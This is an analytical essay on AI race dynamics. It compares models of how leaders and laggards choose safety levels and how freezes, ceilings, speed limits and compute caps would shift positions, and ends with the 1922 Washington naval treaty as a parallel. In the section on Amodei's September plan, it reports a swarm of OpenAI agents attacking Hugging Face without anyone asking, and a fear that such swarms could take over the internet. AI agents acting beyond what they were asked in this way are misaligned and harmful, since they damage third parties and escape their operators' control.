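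A state that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster leaves both states with 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures enmity. Each state, choosing the safety level that is best for itself, sets

*s* = (1 − *η*)*s*′ + 1 / (*m*(1 − *P*))

unless that would exceed 1. Here *s*′ is the rival's safety level, *P* is the state's own chance of winning, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage in performance is. The last term is smaller for a state that is less likely to win, so the laggard takes less care. Extra speed raises a small chance of winning by a larger proportion than it raises a big one, and the laggard's precautions are of no use to it unless it wins.

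With complete enmity (*η* = 1), *m* = 5 and capabilities that both states know, the formulas give these results:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster | Part due to the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 47% | 22 points |
| 1 | 98% | 25% | 17% | 15 points |

At a gap of 0.5, the laggard wins 31 percent of the time, but it would win only about 8 percent if it took as much care as the leader. Most of the chance of winning that it would give up in a freeze therefore depends on its recklessness, and nobody else has much reason to preserve that part.

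Letting the laggard catch up first also seems risky, because the race in the table is most dangerous when the two are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that states cut safety drastically when they learn they are close, and compete less when they learn they are far apart. Making defeat less harmful to the loser makes the race much safer. At a gap of 0.5, halving the enmity raises the laggard's safety level from 29 to 76 percent and cuts the chance of disaster from 47 to about 5 percent.

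A state may cut corners because it wrongly fears it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which went ahead amid uncertainty about Germany's progress and despite Edward Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied.

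When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. The opponent's previous choice was a stronger predictor, with an unsafe choice raising the odds by about 80 percent.

The researchers found the effect of falling behind in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas everyone suffers in the case that matters for a freeze.

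### Catastrophe would hurt the laggard too

The obvious reply to a laggard reluctant to stop is that it has as much to lose as the leader. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a public cost because it threatens developer and rival alike. A laggard that considers only its lost rank is ignoring the risk to its own survival.

The reply is right, but it gives the laggard a stronger reason to want the leader to stop than to stop its own work. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety. If the laggard pauses as well, the chance falls another two percentage points, to 27 percent.

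That result assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both programmes, for instance by using its AI to shut the other down. If the laggard's programme instead runs to completion after the leader has finished, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent even when the leader has paused. Much of the danger the laggard faces then comes from its own recklessness. So how strong the reply is depends on whether a safe leader could protect everyone from a careless laggard, which no one knows.

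*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both stop earning profits if a disaster occurs. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. The firm that is behind can therefore advance without adding any risk until it catches up with the leader, and every step raises its profits.

Great danger may not make a laggard more careful. In an extension of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. Uniformly higher risk prolongs the race in this case, because firms that may not survive anyway have less to protect. They are more restrained when each further advance adds to the risk. A laggard that thinks the leader's current models are already likely to cause a disaster may therefore see little point in holding back.

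A freeze can still be worth signing for the laggard if the leader won't stop otherwise. The laggard's signature then brings about the whole drop from 80 to 27 percent in Gan's simulation, and the reply is persuasive again. But the laggard would do better still if the leader stopped first. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, while the laggard keeps racing. If the laggard catches up with the leader before safety research does, both firms pause, provided they aren't too far beyond what is safe. Similarly, some states finished their nuclear tests before they agreed to stop testing.

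## Why the leader wants to stop only when safely ahead

A leader that stops alone can use the time until the laggard catches up to make its systems safer. A year's lead allows a long stop, but a leader only a few weeks ahead can't learn much in that time, so it will want either a bigger lead or an assurance that the laggard will stop too.

### Spending a lead on safety

For the first year, the laggard's signature makes the world only slightly safer. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 29 if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and to 27 if both do. The signature does spare the leader from using up its lead, though, and it matters more afterwards, when a leader on its own would have to restart. A mutual pause of 24 months brings the chance of catastrophe down to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. (These figures again assume that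 the first to finish ends the danger from both programmes.)

The time helps only if the leader uses it for safety research. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by e^(−*S*). With the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety, a year adds about 1.03 to the stock and cuts later dangers to 36 percent of what they would have been. A leader that pauses can also move the half of its computing power that it had been using for capability research to safety, which then has 11 times as much. Returns diminish, so this produces only 2.2 times the knowledge, but a year at that rate cuts later dangers to about 11 percent. If the leader instead spends its 12 months serving customers and does no dedicated safety or capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent.

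How long a leader can stop depends on who is behind it. Gan varies how much a laggard relies on diffusion while keeping it six months behind:

| Laggard's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | How long the leader can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

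The table's second row may fit the United States and China better than the first row, which is Gan's main case. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. It relies partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. In Gan's model, a laggard with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power does research at a quarter of the leader's pace, so the leader could stop for about nine months.

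The same estimate implies that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown but probably not all of it, because Chinese laboratories would also have less to copy.

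A leader that uses up the whole budget restarts level with its rival. In Gan's main case, it soon pulls ahead again because it has far more computing power. A leader that got ahead through one good idea would have no such advantage, and would restart in the level race that Emery-Xu and colleagues found most dangerous. So a lead based on chips is safer to use up than one based on a discovery.

### Promises that depend on a lead

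In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should be well ahead of China by the time AI could automate AI research, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety if necessary. He also wanted American laboratories to guard their models and methods much more closely, since theft could erase the lead. Both arguments have since appeared in Anthropic's policies and proposals.

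Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The trigger was the state of Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of its rank among AI firms. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for a change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones.

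Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.4, from July, kept an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

A firm will seldom be far enough ahead to meet such a condition, because the leading firms are close together and their order changes within months. A firm also can't see its rivals' unreleased AI models, so it may not know when it has a significant lead. And the condition rules out a pause when the race is close, which is when several models of AI races predict the greatest danger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in.

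Countries have more time to slow down than firms do, but in January 2026 Amodei thought the United States had too little. At Davos, he said the industry couldn't slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He objected to selling AI chips to China partly because the sales left less time to understand the technology's risks.

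By September Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

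Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in order, and that pacing did not mean halting training.

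The second step would address the American companies' fear of one another. If they all slowed down together, none would need a large lead over the others, and they could draw on the national lead instead. Amodei expected this to give them more time without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

Amodei attached conditions to his slowdown plan to protect the US lead. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the catch-up model, the chip controls would slow the laggard's own research,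 and the measures against theft and distillation would slow diffusion. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

But KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes him as writing that global pacing would require China's cooperation. The plan therefore depends on the country it would restrict. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against fearmongering.

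Critics noticed the proposal's timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. The timing fits a leader that wants to stop once it is ahead, but it fits Amodei's explanation equally well, because the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration he described also date from that summer. A wider US lead over China probably doesn't explain his change of mind. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and public estimates show no clear growth in the lag of open-weight models between January and September.

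### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* sets out a plan for building a larger lead. If the United States and its allies stopped Chinese firms from evading export controls and distilling American models, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic expects a lead of that size would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

Gan estimates how much time and safety such measures might buy:

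| Measure against the laggard | Longest pause by the leader alone | Catastrophe risk with a 12-month pause | Catastrophe risk with the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% | 29% |
| Halve the growth of its research capacity | 13.4 months | 28% | 24% |
| Cut its own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Halve diffusion | 15.2 months | 25% | 18% |

Slowing diffusion works best here partly because this laggard gets most of its progress from diffusion. Even so, halving diffusion lengthens the leader's pause by only about three months. Gan doesn't consider what any of these measures would cost or whether they would work. There is some early evidence on distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

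Continuing to race while the measures take effect does not by itself add to the budget. In Gan's full-speed race, the laggard's catch-up time falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9 months. The measures have to make up for that loss before the leader gains any time.

The leader's own systems also become more dangerous the longer it waits to pause. By Gan's formulas, keeping them in use carries a risk of catastrophe of about 0.2 percent a month at the start and about 5 percent a month after 15 months at full speed, when they are halfway up the capability scale. A year-long pause devoted to safety research would carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader's systems if it began at the start, and about 23 percent if it began at month 15.

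In Gan's main case, the leader does best by starting its pause at once, but when Gan extends the full-speed race from 18 months to 36, the leader does best by waiting until month 14.8. A pause starting then leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

In the earlier example, restrictions that halved diffusion let the gap grow from 12 points towards 24, so a freeze signed after the gap had widened would leave the laggard nearly twice as far behind. The prospect of restrictions could still help the leader in bargaining, because a laggard that expects them does better to sign early. Once they have taken effect, the laggard has already borne much of the loss, and the leader may have to offer to lift them to get it to sign.

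In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If China responded by putting more money and chips into its own research, it would cancel some of the time gained from the restrictions.

### When both sides would stop

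A leader is afraid to stop when it is barely ahead, but when it is far ahead, the laggard may be unwilling to stop. The model by Roussel and colleagues shows whether there is a lead in between at which both would stop. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 1, equal to the value of a safe victory, and the other values are the same as earlier.

The laggard will then join a pause only if the leader would win an even contest no more than 57 percent of the time. In that range, both sides will stop if each trusts the other to. The leader will stop without any assurance about the laggard only if it would win at least 68 percent of the time, and in that case the laggard keeps racing. Between 57 and 68 percent, the laggard won't stop and the leader won't stop alone, so both race.

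On these numbers, a leader that puts off an agreement until it feels safe enough to stop alone has waited too long, because the laggard is no longer willing to stop past 57 percent. If both fear catastrophe more, the ranges in which they are willing to stop overlap. At a catastrophe cost of 1.5, the leader is willing to stop alone from about 61 percent, and the laggard is willing to stop too until 71 percent. The ranges start to overlap at a cost of about 1.26. The real threshold is probably higher, because the mutual pause in this model doesn't fix positions as a freeze would.

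Gan's work on verification contains a similar tension. A mutual pause works only if each country can detect a secret advance in time to respond and the monitoring costs less than each country gains from cooperating. In the main case, both conditions hold until month 18.9, when the laggard's catch-up time has shrunk to 6.9 months. Once the catch-up time is shorter than that, deterring a secret advance would take more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for.

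A pause is easier to sustain when the leader is clearly ahead. If the laggard does more of its own research, at 27 percent of the leader's pace instead of 13, the pause is supportable only until month 8, and at 42 percent only until month 2.5. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start, so at Gan's prices no agreement is possible, even if the laggard is still six months behind. If the two countries have equal capability, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a secret programme needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the pause lasts until month 12.4, but if it needs only six months, the pause can't start.

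The division of control favours near-equality instead. The pause ends much sooner if the leader expects more than half of the control:

| Leader's share of control | Laggard's payoff from complying | Shortest catch-up time at which the pause holds | Last month at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.68 | 5.4 months | 25.7 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
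| 60% | 2.14 | 11.2 months | 2.9 |

A laggard that cheats successfully gets complete control, which is worth 3.2 to it regardless of the share it would have had otherwise. A smaller share therefore makes cheating more tempting and reduces how much monitoring the laggard is willing to pay for.

A larger lead would presumably raise the leader's share too, but Gan says the model does not link them. The separate results still allow a rough comparison. At the start of a pause, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the laggard's catch-up time. Raising the leader's share from 50 to 57 percent adds the same 2.9 months to the catch-up time that the pause requires. So if halving diffusion also raised the leader's share by more than about seven percentage points, it would make an agreement harder to sustain. The leader could avoid this by keeping its head start and giving the laggard a larger share of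 control.

### If the careful party stops alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that if it alone stopped, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

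The argument is persuasive for firms that are nearly level. If one of three close rivals stops, the other two take the lead within weeks, and the most careful firm has given up its influence for very little extra safety research. The argument does not rule out a pause by a firm with a significant lead, or an agreement that stops everyone.

The argument is less persuasive for a leader with months to spare. In Gan's main case, such a leader can stop for a year, do far more safety research than before and still finish first. It also leaves out how the careful firm affects the others by staying in the race. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

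In Gan's simulations, stopping alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent if the laggard completes its programme whatever the leader does. But if the laggard also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the leader's pause lowers the chance from 94 to 47 percent. A careful leader that stops alone therefore has good reason to give its safety research away.

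## Stop, ceiling or speed limit: how the rule decides who gains

Bellamy expects a freeze to keep the leader ahead. That holds if everybody has to stop training, but some rules would slow the leader and leave a laggard free to catch up. A *ceiling* bars systems above a set level of capability but lets weaker ones improve up to it. A *speed limit* caps how fast any party may advance. Governments could also ration the computing power used for training, either with one cap for everyone or with quotas proportional to each party's current use.

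### Five rules for the same race

In the earlier example, the leader is at 100 and the laggard at 88, and each gains two points a month. A laggard that depends on diffusion gets 0.4 of its two points from its own research, while one with strong research gets 1.6. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the first laggard has about 4 percent of the leader's chips and the second has about 64 percent.

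In the table, the speed limit is one point a month. The equal cap limits every party to a quarter of the leader's present computing power, and the quotas cut each party to a quarter of its own. All three rules halve the leader's speed.

| Rule | Gap after a year, diffusion-dependent laggard | Gap after a year, laggard with strong research | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 points | 12 points | 6 months |
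| Stop to all capability training | 12 | 12 | 18 months |
| Ceiling at 100 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Equal speed limit | 12 | 12 | 12 months |
| Equal cap on training compute | 6 | 8 | 6 or 8 months |
| Quotas proportional to present use | 7 | 10 | 7 or 10 months |

A stop and an equal speed limit both preserve the leader's 12-point lead. The speed limit doubles the lag in time because the leader now takes a year to gain 12 points instead of six months.

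Under a ceiling, the laggard catches up with the leader within a year. A higher ceiling only delays this. If the ceiling were 110, the leader would reach it in five months and the diffusion-dependent laggard a year later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a much higher ceiling that would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A laggard gains nothing from such a limit until the leader reaches it.

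An equal cap on compute removes the leader's advantage in chips but doesn't affect diffusion. The laggard with strong research also loses chips but still gains ground, because both sides now do research at the same speed and only the laggard has anything to copy. The diffusion-dependent laggard is far below the cap. If it immediately bought enough chips to reach the cap, the gap after a year would be about two points instead of six.

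Proportional quotas narrow the gap in Gan's formula, even though everyone keeps the same share of computing power, because the formula assumes that copying takes no chips. In practice, distillation takes some. If the quotas also halved the rate of diffusion, the gap would stay at 12 points, as it does under the speed limit. Quotas also prevent a laggard from catching up by buying more computing power, which an equal cap allows.

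The effect of a speed limit depends on whether it caps the capability level allowed at a given date or each party's own speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level get built. A law that set such dates would work as a ceiling that rises on a schedule. If the ceiling rose by one point a month, the leader would have to keep to it, while a laggard below it could advance at any speed. After a year, the laggard that depends on diffusion would be six points behind and the laggard with strong research only two. If the limit applied to each party's own speed, both would be 12 points behind.

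These results also assume the race would otherwise continue at its present speed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the leader in the example doubled its speed and the laggard's own research did not, the gap would grow towards 27 points for the diffusion-dependent laggard and 72 for the one with strong research. A speed limit at today's two points a month would keep the gap at 12. So a laggard that expects AI to accelerate the leader's research has a good reason to want even an equal speed limit.

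Some supporters of pacing want a looser limit. Dean Ball, who signed a letter calling for pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. With a limit of three points a month, the laggard that relies on diffusion would fall about 20 points behind instead of 27.

A rule could also openly favour laggards. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who opposes slowing AI's self-improvement but suggested this rule for people who want to slow it. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier then could not advance, by definition. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The frontier would already have moved by the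 time the rival, as the new leader, had to stop using its own model for frontier research.

### Exemptions and start dates

Any rule has to say what happens to models that are half trained or finished but unreleased. If a stop allows the leader to complete a model that will score 106, it fixes the gap at 18 points instead of 12. (Naval negotiators had the same problem in 1921 with warships under construction.)

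Exempting training already under way can also penalise a careful firm. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. A stop in December with this exemption would have prevented Anthropic from starting but let any rival that had already started finish.

A ban on large training runs may also allow research on algorithms to continue. Suppose that during a one-year stop each side's own research continues at half its usual speed, and the results go into the first models after the restart. The leader saves up 12 points of improvement. The diffusion-dependent laggard saves up 2.4, and it can't easily copy methods that the leader has not yet used in a product. If nothing leaks, this laggard restarts almost 22 points behind. The laggard with strong research restarts about 14 behind.

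Anthropic's delay had this feature on a small scale. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

An announced start date gives everyone a reason to rush. Suppose governments announce a stop six months ahead, and both sides move chips and staff from other work to speed up their research by 50%. The leader reaches 118 by the deadline instead of 112. Its lead grows to about 15 points over the diffusion-dependent laggard and 13 over the other. Development then stops at a more dangerous level of capability, after months in which both sides neglected safety work.

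Different rules create different incentives before they take effect. If the ceiling will be set at the frontier on the starting day, the leader can raise it by moving faster before then. If quotas will depend on chip use over the coming year, everyone has a reason to use more chips that year. Negotiators could remove both incentives by choosing a date that has already passed, though each side would then argue for the date that suited it.

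Thresholds that exempt small developers usually help laggards. If a rule's duties began at 95 in the example, the laggard could gain seven points before the duties applied. It might then stay at 94 if the burden of the duties outweighed the benefit of the next few points.

### Amodei's waiting period and safety thresholds

In the second part of his essay, from November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed five principles for an American law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

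Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the principles in more detail. Under three of them, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also kept his September proposal for outside evaluators.

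The other two principles affect the order of the race more directly. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the other, regulators would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't propose specific values for them.

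Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait for "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If the law used the same words, the wait would slow whoever was in front, while a follower whose new model only matched the frontier could start using that model the same day.

A waiting period for each new model might not slow developers by much. Häggström, who thinks 14 days hopelessly inadequate, supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 60 days would add up to almost a year. But when Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, and 14-day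 waits by 37. The delays are this short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Even a 126-day wait could change the order of a close race. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A Chinese laboratory not bound by the law could close between a third and two-thirds of that gap while the Americans waited. It would probably gain less, because it would have less to copy, and the chip restrictions that Amodei also wants would slow it further.

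The capability thresholds work as ceilings that each company has to pass separately. Suppose one is set at 106 and takes a company six months of safety work to pass. The leader arrives in month 3 and moves on in month 9, when the diffusion-dependent laggard is less than four points behind. The laggard reaches 106 about three months later. If it can adopt the leader's safety methods and pass at once, it has nearly halved the original gap. If it has to do its own six months of work, it will be about 19 points behind when it moves on, further than when it started. Whoever controls the safety methods therefore strongly influences who gains.

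Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks incumbents would benefit. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller firms partly answers this objection. A distant laggard would have no new duties, but one about to catch up would have to pay for lawyers and testers.

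Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they chose to. If he is right, the reports would burden honest firms the most, whether they were ahead or behind in the race.

### A ceiling on prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a shared ceiling for all developers, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

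Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to cross a limit until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He didn't say where the initial limit should be, do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

A limit at 0.76 would let every laggard improve its predictions to that point while the leader waited. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. A leader with better methods for this later training could stay at 0.76 and still extend its lead. Pachocki recognises the weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

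### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research.

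The limits are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

This cap is nominally the same for everyone, but it is well below the compute that leading developers already use. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 20 times the limit. The cap's effect depends on what happens to existing models, and MIRI intends to preserve access to current, safe applications. If the leader keeps its models, the cap works much like a stop and the leader gains, because a laggard can't legally repeat the training that produced those models.

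If countries instead had to retire every model above the limit, both sides would fall back to whatever a legal run could produce. If that was 80 in the example, the leader would lose 20 points and the laggard eight, and they would be level.

A laggard might also narrow the gap by distilling the leader's model in a run small enough to be legal, unless the research restrictions prevented it. Those restrictions also affect how long the cap stays effective. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for compute limits, warned that regulators would have to update the limits as better algorithms made AI more powerful for the same compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year, then after four years a legal run would match one that had originally needed 16 times as much, and the side with the best algorithms would benefit first.

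*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes other treaty proposals, which would reserve all development above a compute threshold for a joint international laboratory. Bilge would set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil at 10²⁴. The leader would give up its separate programme above the threshold, and a laggard with a seat in the laboratory would share in the most advanced work. This could be better for the laggard than a ceiling, because the laggard would also share in any later advances.

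### Who leads at the restart

The laggard's gain under a ceiling may not last. When the ceiling lifts and both sides resume from 100, the leader in the example still does more of its own research. It regains half of its old 12-point lead in about five months against the diffusion-dependent laggard, and in about 21 months against the laggard with strong research. In the meantime, the race between the two sides is dangerously close.

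A permanent ceiling would avoid that race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If such a ban were worldwide and lasted, a laggard that reached the ceiling could expect to stay level with the leaders in capability.

The order can change after a stop if the parties kept buying chips during it. Suppose the stop lasts two years, during which the leader doubles its computing power and the laggard with strong research increases its own eightfold. The laggard restarts 12 points behind but with about two and a half times as many chips as the leader, and overtakes it in a little over six months. The same eightfold increase would do much less for the diffusion-dependent laggard, which would still have only 16 percent of the leader's chips and remain about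 13 points behind.

The leader might well buy more chips than the laggard, since it has the best model to sell. But a government could decide to fill data centres during a stop because they would give it an advantage at the restart. A laggard with that plan should prefer a long stop to a short one, and the leader would have reason to seek a limit on chip purchases before it signed. Export controls, if they remained in force, would similarly limit a Chinese laggard to the extent that it couldn't replace American chips with its own.

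## How the 1922 naval ratios were negotiated

In the winter of 1921–22, five governments agreed to stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which they measured naval strength. The negotiators had to decide what to do with half-built ships, and whether the leader was the country with the most ships or the one that would soon have the most. They also needed something to offer Japan in return for accepting a smaller fleet. Their treaty, signed in Washington on 6 February 1922, limited the United States and Britain to equal tonnage, Japan to 60 percent of that amount, and France and Italy to a third of it each.

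### Three navies in 1921

Britain led in capital ships afloat, with about a million tons against roughly 730,000 for the United States and 460,000 for Japan. But the war had weakened its economy, and it faced labour unrest at home, revolts in Ireland and India, and fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan. In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (eds. Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of historians' studies, Erik Goldstein thinks it unlikely that any British government could have found more money for naval supremacy.

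The United States led in ships under construction. Of the 16 capital ships in its 1916 programme, one was finished by the autumn of 1921, and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 percent complete. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to the collection, writes that finishing them would have given the United States the most modern and powerful battle fleet in the world. A newspaper of 15 November 1921, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reported a forecast that by 1924 the United States would have 18 capital ships designed since the 1916 battle of Jutland, and Britain would have one, the battlecruiser *Hood*.

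Japan was trying to keep up with the Americans through its "eight-eight" programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, designed the programme and was the first to see that Japan couldn't complete it. In February 1919 he told a parliamentary budget committee that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". A recession followed. According to Sadao Asada's chapter on the Japanese navy in the collection, Kato was hoping for an occasion to end the race when the American invitation arrived.

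### Hughes's proposal

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a list of ships to scrap instead of the welcome speech his audience expected. The audience included prime ministers, admirals, the entire US Congress and some 400 journalists, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

The speech and the written plan, which the US Senate published together in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, rested on four principles. All programmes for building capital ships would end. Each navy would also scrap some of its older ships. The reductions would take account of the navies' "existing strength". Capital ship tonnage would be the measure of each navy's overall strength, with smaller warships allowed in proportion. Nobody would begin a new capital ship for ten years, and no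 replacement after that could exceed 35,000 tons.

In tons, the plan came to this:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,100 |
| Older ships to scrap | 227,740 | 411,375 | 159,828 |
| Ships to keep | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 |
| Limit once replacement began | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

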